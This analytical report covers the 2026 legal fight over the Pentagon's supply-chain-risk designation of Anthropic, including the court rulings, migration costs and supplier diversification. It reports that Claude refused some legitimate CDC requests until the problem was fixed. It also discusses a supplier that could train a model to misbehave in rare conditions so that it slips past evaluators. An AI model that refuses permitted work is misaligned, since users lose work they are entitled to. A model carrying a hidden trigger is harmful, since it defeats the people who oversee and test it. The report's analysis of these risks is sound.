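Anthropic presented its limits as safeguards. Amodei wrote to Michael that they came from understanding how the models behave, including how they fail. The company considered Claude not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

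The weapons ban rests mostly on a claim about reliability, much like the "operational design domain" in the British rules, which states the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The Pentagon could have tested that claim, and the ban might reasonably have ended once a model performed well enough. The surveillance ban is mainly about law and values, which testing could not settle. The Pentagon has a stronger case there, because legislators and courts normally decide what surveillance is permissible. But Anthropic was declining to sell its product for one purpose, and the Pentagon remained free to buy a different product.

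Michael's original fear of sabotage is harder to support. On 17 March, he told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, his second declaration left that out and discussed only the risk that a future version would contain hidden changes. Anthropic gave the court undisputed evidence that a deployed model does not change, and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it.

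Hidden changes are a more serious concern. Passing tests shows only that a model rarely fails under the conditions tested, so a supplier that trained a model to misbehave in rare circumstances might get it past evaluators. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its testing would miss such a change. That lack of evidence was enough to decide the case, but it does not show that the testing would catch a hidden change. Still, the same risk exists with every supplier whose training the Pentagon cannot inspect, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

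A model can also refuse requests without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An unexpected refusal could be much more dangerous in a military operation. Officials can test for refusals in advance with realistic requests, and would need to do so with any supplier's model, whatever the contract allows.

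Anthropic's leverage came mainly from its control over future models. An isolated model keeps working after its supplier withdraws, but at the current pace of improvement it soon falls well behind newer ones. Isolation therefore protects the Pentagon from a sudden shutdown, but to stay current the Pentagon still needs new models from a company that decides how to train them and on what terms to sell them.

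### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. The two cases ran separately because Congress had assigned challenges to designations under one of the laws exclusively to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 provision on Pentagon purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
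| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, as the appeals court read it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
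| Position in November 2026 | Set aside | In force, with a rehearing request pending |

In San Francisco, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that the 2010 law deals with covert sabotage, not with a company that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had not explained, as the law requires, why milder measures would not work. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

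Lin found the official reasons unconvincing partly because Hegseth had, within days, treated Anthropic both as so essential that he might compel it to supply the Pentagon and as a danger to national security. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still end its contracts by lawful means. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

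In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law does not require a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny, which quotes the opinion at length, the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it has no way to switch off a deployed model. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI that stays "trapped in amber". This reply is the strongest part of the opinion because it matches the leverage Anthropic had.

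Other parts are weaker. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Yet the California record contained no evidence that Anthropic could shut down a deployed model, and refusals are a risk with any model. The majority also held that Hegseth could make a clean break with Anthropic instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. That saved the Pentagon time but left open whether a narrower exclusion, such as one covering weapons systems, would have been enough.

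On free speech, the majority found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI. It also rejected the complaint about advance notice, because Anthropic had since seen the supporting material and asked Hegseth to reconsider, which he declined to do on 3 June. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. The two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, but their readings of the two laws are compatible.

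Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she argued that in this context it means deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

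If the majority's reading stands, it may also affect what suppliers tell the Pentagon. An official who approves a model needs to know where it is likely to fail, and its developer is often the best source. A company that has seen Anthropic lose its contracts may hesitate to state in its terms that a model is not reliable enough for a particular use. It could still accept the "any lawful use" clause and report the weakness separately, but the clause would let officials ignore the warning.

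Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. A week later, 17 former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, supported the request. They argued that the designation was a pretext and that the Pentagon had never explained why it should conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

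Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast. Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, showed no decision on the request by mid-November.

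### What the switch cost

By the time of the break, Claude was hard to separate from the systems around it. Military staff used it through partners' platforms, and contractors had built it into products or used it to make them. Contractors could replace the model in a product, but it was less clear what to do about work Claude had helped produce, such as code. Technology trade groups told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on this, and described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and companies re-engineering products to keep their Pentagon business. In the Washington case, the Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

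The effects spread beyond defence. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic estimated in court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but Lin's early order prevented much of that loss.

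The Pentagon's migration overran the 180 days set by the removal order, which ended at the start of September. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work in Maven had moved months earlier, which suggests that the remaining work was in systems less prepared for a change of model.

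Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memorandum against it, so he had good reason to describe the replacements favourably. The comparison may also have been uneven, because if the Pentagon stopped installing new versions of Claude in March, users were comparing an older model with models up to six months newer. METR estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 4.3 months, which means it grows about 2.6 times in six months. A newer model would therefore probably have looked better whoever made it.

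There is little independent evidence in either direction. The Pentagon has published no comparison of Maven's speed or accuracy before and after the change. The official who worked so much faster with Claude at home was comparing it with GenAI.mil, which never offered Claude, so that doesn't show what classified users lost. The best evidence that Claude mattered is that Central Command used it in Maven to generate targets in the campaign against Iran, but ChatGPT or Grok might do as well if they were equally well integrated.

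### Agencies that kept Anthropic's models

Civilian agencies obeyed the President's order quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. The agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. After Lin blocked the order on 26 March, the administration responded by withdrawing its labels and allowing government employees and contractors to continue using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

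Some agencies soon wanted more from Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced a programme to use its new model, Mythos, to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. According to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos that month, while the White House budget office prepared rules for other agencies to use it. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April, and both sides called the talks productive.

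The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so one part of the department was adopting an Anthropic model while the rest was removing the company's models. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that Michael still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 1 May but described Mythos as "a separate national security moment".

Lin thought that a government that genuinely feared sabotage would not seek this kind of collaboration, and she noted that the government had offered no explanation. Officials may have decided that Mythos was worth the risk because they had no equal substitute, while ChatGPT and Grok could replace Claude in Maven. That would be a reasonable judgement, of the kind leaders make when they grant a waiver. But it would mean that officials could manage the risk from Anthropic case by case, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's claim that only exclusion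 would be enough.

### One supplier or several

Michael said the Pentagon was wrong to rely on one model, and would have been wrong even without the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its rivals. The Pentagon addressed this through its May agreements with other companies. Having more suppliers reduces the risk of being left without a model. If, hypothetically, each supplier had an independent 10 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, the chance of losing all of them would be 1 percent with two suppliers and 0.1 percent with three.

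Suppliers' troubles may well be related, however. If there is a 2 percent chance of an event that cuts off all of them, such as a failure of the cloud that hosts them, adding more suppliers cannot reduce the department's risk of losing them all below 2 percent. The Pentagon also requires the same clause from every AI supplier, so a new demand could set it against several at once. Hegseth told Amodei that the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, and those companies may not always agree with the Pentagon either.

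Each extra supplier also adds work for the officials who approve models. A supplier that releases a new version every three months needs four reviews a year on one network. Three such suppliers, each on IL5, IL6 and a top secret network, need 36 reviews a year. Officials can reduce the work by accepting one another's results and rerunning the same tests on each model. But if the number of reviewers stays the same, the Pentagon will probably have to review each version less thoroughly or keep using some outdated models.

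An approved alternative is useful only if staff can switch to it quickly. It needs access to the same data, and staff need some practice with it, since its strengths and mistakes will differ. Switching is much easier when the surrounding system is already in place, as it was in Maven. The Pentagon could keep a second model ready in each important system and have staff use it regularly, which would cost more but would also show them where the two models' answers differ.

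Having several suppliers also weakens each one's bargaining position. That helps the Pentagon get good prices and new versions, but a company that wants to limit dangerous uses has less influence when a competitor will accept the work without limits. Decisions about autonomous weapons then depend more on the Pentagon's own safeguards, including the senior review that the Barrier Removal Board can waive.

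The department also still depends on Palantir, which Michael did not mention. Palantir supplied the platform through which Claude reached classified networks, and it still runs Maven now that other companies' models have replaced Claude there. Changing the model was comparatively easy because Palantir's software stayed in place. Replacing Palantir in a dispute would be much harder, because the Pentagon would have to replace the system that lets it switch between models.
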